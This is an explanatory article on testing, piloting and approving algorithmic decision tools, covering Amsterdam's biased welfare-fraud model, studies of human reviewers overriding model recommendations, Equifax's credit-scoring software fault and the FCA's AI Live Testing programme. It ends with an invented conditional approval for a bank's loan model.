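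The model was an explainable boosting machine, which people can read fairly easily. It used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit people's homes. The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only around 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

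The city measured fairness by the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. In one set of results for the first model, this was 17.7% for people without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% for Dutch citizens. Measuring the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged would have shown the opposite disparity, with 33% for non-Dutch applicants and 40% for Dutch applicants. The city preferred the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

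Before the pilot, the city did what was in effect a shadow run, using the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city tested its caseworkers too and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

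The developers corrected the model by reweighting its training data. They gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one among cases that had deserved investigation, and did the reverse among the other cases. The gap by nationality almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The city then used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. Its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register lists the pilot as planned for April to July 2023, while Lighthouse Reports dates it to June to August. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. It also sent more people to investigators than the old process had, and was hardly any better at identifying those who warranted investigation.

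The project team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found such a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. The city estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

### What Amsterdam's tests got right and wrong

The shadow run revealed a large bias before it could harm anyone, and measuring the caseworkers gave the city a baseline for judging the model. The pilot was also useful because it showed that the model failed on both fairness and accuracy, and the city acted on the result.

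The city could probably have avoided the excess investigations. A model trained on data in which more than half of the cases deserve investigation will tend to overestimate the risk among ordinary applicants, so a cut-off of 0.56 flags too many of them. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off, and a calibration check on recent applications could have shown by how much.

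The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The correction may have been too strong for the 2023 applicants, and chance may have contributed. As a hypothetical example, suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 22% of them and 18% of the men. The ratio of these rates would be 1.22, with a 95% interval from 1.00 to 1.49, so 1,600 cases would barely be enough to establish a gap of this size.

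The city appears to have moved the corrected model straight from testing to the pilot. A second shadow run, on applications that arrived after the correction, might have revealed the reversal without sending anyone to an investigator. A bank that changes a model to close a gap should also do a shadow run on new applications, because the data that guided the correction will tend to make it look successful.

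The tests also covered only the groups the city had listed, which did not include parents. Lighthouse Reports found that the model wrongly flagged parents more often than other people, and that the reweighting had widened this gap. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that equal results by nationality could still hide unfairness to groups such as migrant women.

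Accounts of the pilot differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications independently. The reporters' article describes a human review of each one, but according to Lighthouse Reports' technical account, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening. If the second account is right, the city could no longer compare the two during the pilot, when it needed to. It has since gone back to caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected.

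### What human reviewers change

Organisations often add a human reviewer to catch a model's mistakes. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether reviewers also prevent discrimination. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs, and saw the applicants' gender, nationality, age, education, income and interview score. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay, so the professionals' pay could depend on how well they chose.

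One group made decisions without a model's recommendations. A second received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. A third received them from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans.

| Recommendations | Effect of applicants' gender | Effect of applicants' nationality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Participants favoured women | Participants favoured Germans |
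| Fair model | No clear preference | The preference for Germans remained |
| Generic model | Participants favoured men | Participants favoured Germans |

The professionals followed both models equally often, although the researchers had told them which one could lead them to discriminate. Their review therefore did not stop the discriminatory model, and they still showed their own preference by nationality when the model was fair. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, too rarely to earn more than professionals who had decided alone. The stakes were a few euros and the applicants were rows in a table, so behaviour in a real credit department may differ.

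Selective overrides can make the decisions unfair even if the model treats both groups equally. In this invented example, underwriters may overrule any recommendation:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Model recommends approval | 700 | 700 |
| Underwriters refuse against the recommendation | 70 | 14 |
| Underwriters approve against the recommendation | 15 | 60 |
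| Final approvals | 645 | 746 |

The adverse impact ratio is 1.00 for the model's recommendations and 0.86 for the underwriters' final decisions. The underwriters overruled the model in only 8% of cases, so the overall override rate would probably raise no concern. Compliance staff need the overrides broken down by group and by direction, with the underwriter's reason for each.

Overrides can also help. In a field experiment that Tian Lu of Arizona State University describes in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), some loan officers could see the main factors behind the model's recommendation and others could not. Those who saw the factors did not disagree with the model much more often, but they chose better cases, typically ones where the factors seemed to contradict each other. Working with the model, officers refused fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more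 bad ones. Officers who disagreed too often made decisions worse. The model was already very accurate, so the whole gain came from a few well-chosen corrections.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a study of small-business loans by Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), found that loan officers contributed more to profits when they gathered information the model lacked, and less when they were mentally tired or distrusted algorithms. An underwriter who only rereads the model's inputs is therefore unlikely to do better than the model.

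Some reviewers hardly respond to the score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American college. Admissions officers saw a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random, and their decisions barely depended on which one they saw. This protects applicants from the arbitrary choice of model. But if underwriters behave the same way, a bank could pilot a faulty model with reviewers in place and see normal results, then face the full effect of the model's errors when it removes the reviewers to save money.

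### Faults in the installed software

A model can pass every test and still produce wrong scores because of the software around it. On 17 March 2022, the American credit bureau Equifax changed the code on a server that calculates scores for lenders. According to the CFPB (2025), the software then worked out date-based inputs from a fixed date instead of the current one. If that date had been 1 March 2020, a payment missed in March 2019 would have looked one year old instead of three, and the borrower's score would have been too low. The scoring formulas, including FICO's, had not changed.

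According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), Equifax began investigating the problem on 22 March and fully resolved it on 8 April. By then, more than 600,000 people had received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Lenders may have offered thousands of these people worse terms.

In January 2025, the CFPB ordered Equifax to pay $15 million after finding that it had put "test code" into a live system. The penalty also covers Equifax's handling of consumers' disputes. The company also paid $485,000 to Pennsylvania and $725,000 to New York. In August 2026, a federal court gave preliminary approval to a $100 million class settlement for about four million people, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). That is about $25 each before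 legal fees if everyone claims. Equifax denies wrongdoing. The final hearing is due on 22 January 2027 (ConsumerAffairs, 2026).

A shadow run of the new code would probably have caught the error. If the old and new code score the same live requests and the update isn't supposed to affect scores, any difference is a fault. Saved test applications might have missed the error, because testers often fix the date so that the same file gives the same score each time, and faulty code can look correct under a fixed date. Some test cases therefore need to run with the real date.

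A lender can't inspect a credit bureau's server, and the lender's usual statistics may not reveal a scoring error. If one score in 20 falls by 15 points, the average falls by less than one point. But if the lender regularly receives scores for 500 existing customers, it would see about 25 scores drop by 15 points overnight.

### The FCA's AI Live Testing

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set up its AI Live Testing programme to move firms past what one official called "POC paralysis", in which they run one proof of concept after another and never launch, according to QA Financial (2026). Firms get help with risk management and live monitoring from the FCA and Advai, which specialises in testing AI. The trials involve real customers under controlled conditions, Retail Banker International (2026) reports.

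The first group had seven participants, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and explored uses such as debt resolution, financial advice and complaints handling. A second group of eight, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, began testing in April 2026. Its projects include investment support, credit score information for consumers, payments by AI agents and checks for money laundering. The uses that the FCA (2026) lists for this group do not include decisions to grant or refuse loans.

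The FCA plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, so nobody outside the programme can yet judge whether live testing prevents harm. In October 2026, it published 20 short case studies of good and poor practice, which draw partly on the programme, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice* (2026). The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that some firms set up governance only after deployment or did not adapt their monitoring when a system changed. The National Law Review adds that staff at some firms then had no clear way to escalate a problem or challenge a decision. These findings also come from ordinary supervision, so they aren't an evaluation of live testing. Participants applied to join and are given expert help, so they may do better than other firms would alone.

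### Does a pilot experiment on customers?

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a group of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, opposed Smart Check. In March 2022, it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. The council also considered the tool disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. People who need welfare can hardly refuse to take part in a pilot, and those it harms may gain nothing from what the city learns.

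The usual reply is that the existing process also harms people and may never have been tested. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping the pilot meant returning to caseworkers with their own biases. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council, agreed that the old process discriminated, but she and other advocates wanted the city to work on different problems, such as the cost of living.

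The reply is convincing when the alternative is to launch the tool for everyone at once, because a pilot then exposes fewer people to the same risk. It is weaker when the organisation could improve the old process instead of using the tool. A pilot is also easier to defend if the organisation doesn't know which process is better. If a shadow run has already shown that the tool treats one group worse, the organisation would knowingly expose that group to harm by running a pilot.

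A bank can reduce the risk by having an underwriter review every refusal before the letter goes out. This protects applicants but changes what the pilot measures, so the bank has to record the tool's original recommendation as well as the final decision. It should also decide beforehand how to compensate people if it finds a fault.

### What an approval can say

If the evidence arrives in stages, a plain "approved" claims too much. Compliance staff can instead approve a particular version for particular cases, on conditions. In this invented approval for the car-loan tool, the bank receives about 200,000 applications a year:

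| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Model version 3.2 with a cut-off of 620, for car loans of up to $40,000 through the bank's website |
| Excluded cases | Applicants with less than a year of credit history or a recent student-loan delinquency; an underwriter decides these |
| Stages | 5% of applications in January and February 2027, 25% from March to August, all from September if the committee agrees |
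| Measures to watch | Missing data and the population stability index every week; approval rates, gaps between groups and overrides every month; missed payments after six months |
| Limits that trigger a pause | A software fault that puts false reasons in letters; a monthly approval rate more than 5 points from the shadow run; an adverse impact ratio below 0.90; more than 26 of the first 850 borrowers missing a payment within six months |
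| Who may pause | The head of compliance or the head of credit risk, each acting alone; only the committee may restart the tool |
| Changes that require a new test | A retrained model, a new cut-off, another brand of credit score, an update to the payslip software, applications through dealers, or more than 60 files a day for each underwriter |
| Expiry | 31 March 2029, when the bank will know the 24-month outcomes of the first loans |

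The limits have to suit the number of cases. In the first stage, the tool decides about 190 applications a week. If it approves half of them, chance alone would move the weekly approval rate by more than 5 percentage points about once every six weeks, and staff would soon ignore an alarm set at that limit. The monthly approval rate would move that much by chance less than 1% of the time.

The limit on missed payments follows the same logic. If 2% of borrowers normally miss a payment in their first six months, the bank expects 17 among 850. At that rate, the number would exceed the limit of 26 by chance less than 2% of the time. If the true rate were 4%, it would exceed the limit about nine times out of ten.

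The adverse impact ratio needs more cases than the first stage provides. If 340 of its 1,700 applicants are Black and the tool approves about half of each group, a true ratio of 0.95 could easily be measured as anything from 0.84 to 1.07. The bank can solve this by continuing the shadow run on the other 95% of applications. With all 33,000 applications from the two months, the margin of error shrinks to about 0.03 either way, not counting any error from estimating race. This ratio covers only the tool's recommendations, so the bank still has to check the underwriters' overrides separately, and small numbers will limit that check at first.

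Each change on the list calls for a different test. For an update to the payslip software, staff can test it on the saved applications and then do a short shadow run. A new cut-off requires a new swap set and new ratios between groups. If the bank starts to accept applications through dealers, it needs evidence about how the dealers' customers repay, and should return to the 5% stage for those customers. A heavier workload for underwriters changes no code, but it can lead them to click through cases without really reviewing them, so staff should compare overrides before and after the workload increases.

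The power to pause, which reviewers should also have under the OCC's framework, does little good if an executive can reverse a pause the same afternoon, so in the example only the committee can restart the tool. The bank also has to keep the old tool working, with current data and staff who know how to run it, so that it can process applications during a pause. It should practise switching back to the old tool before January.
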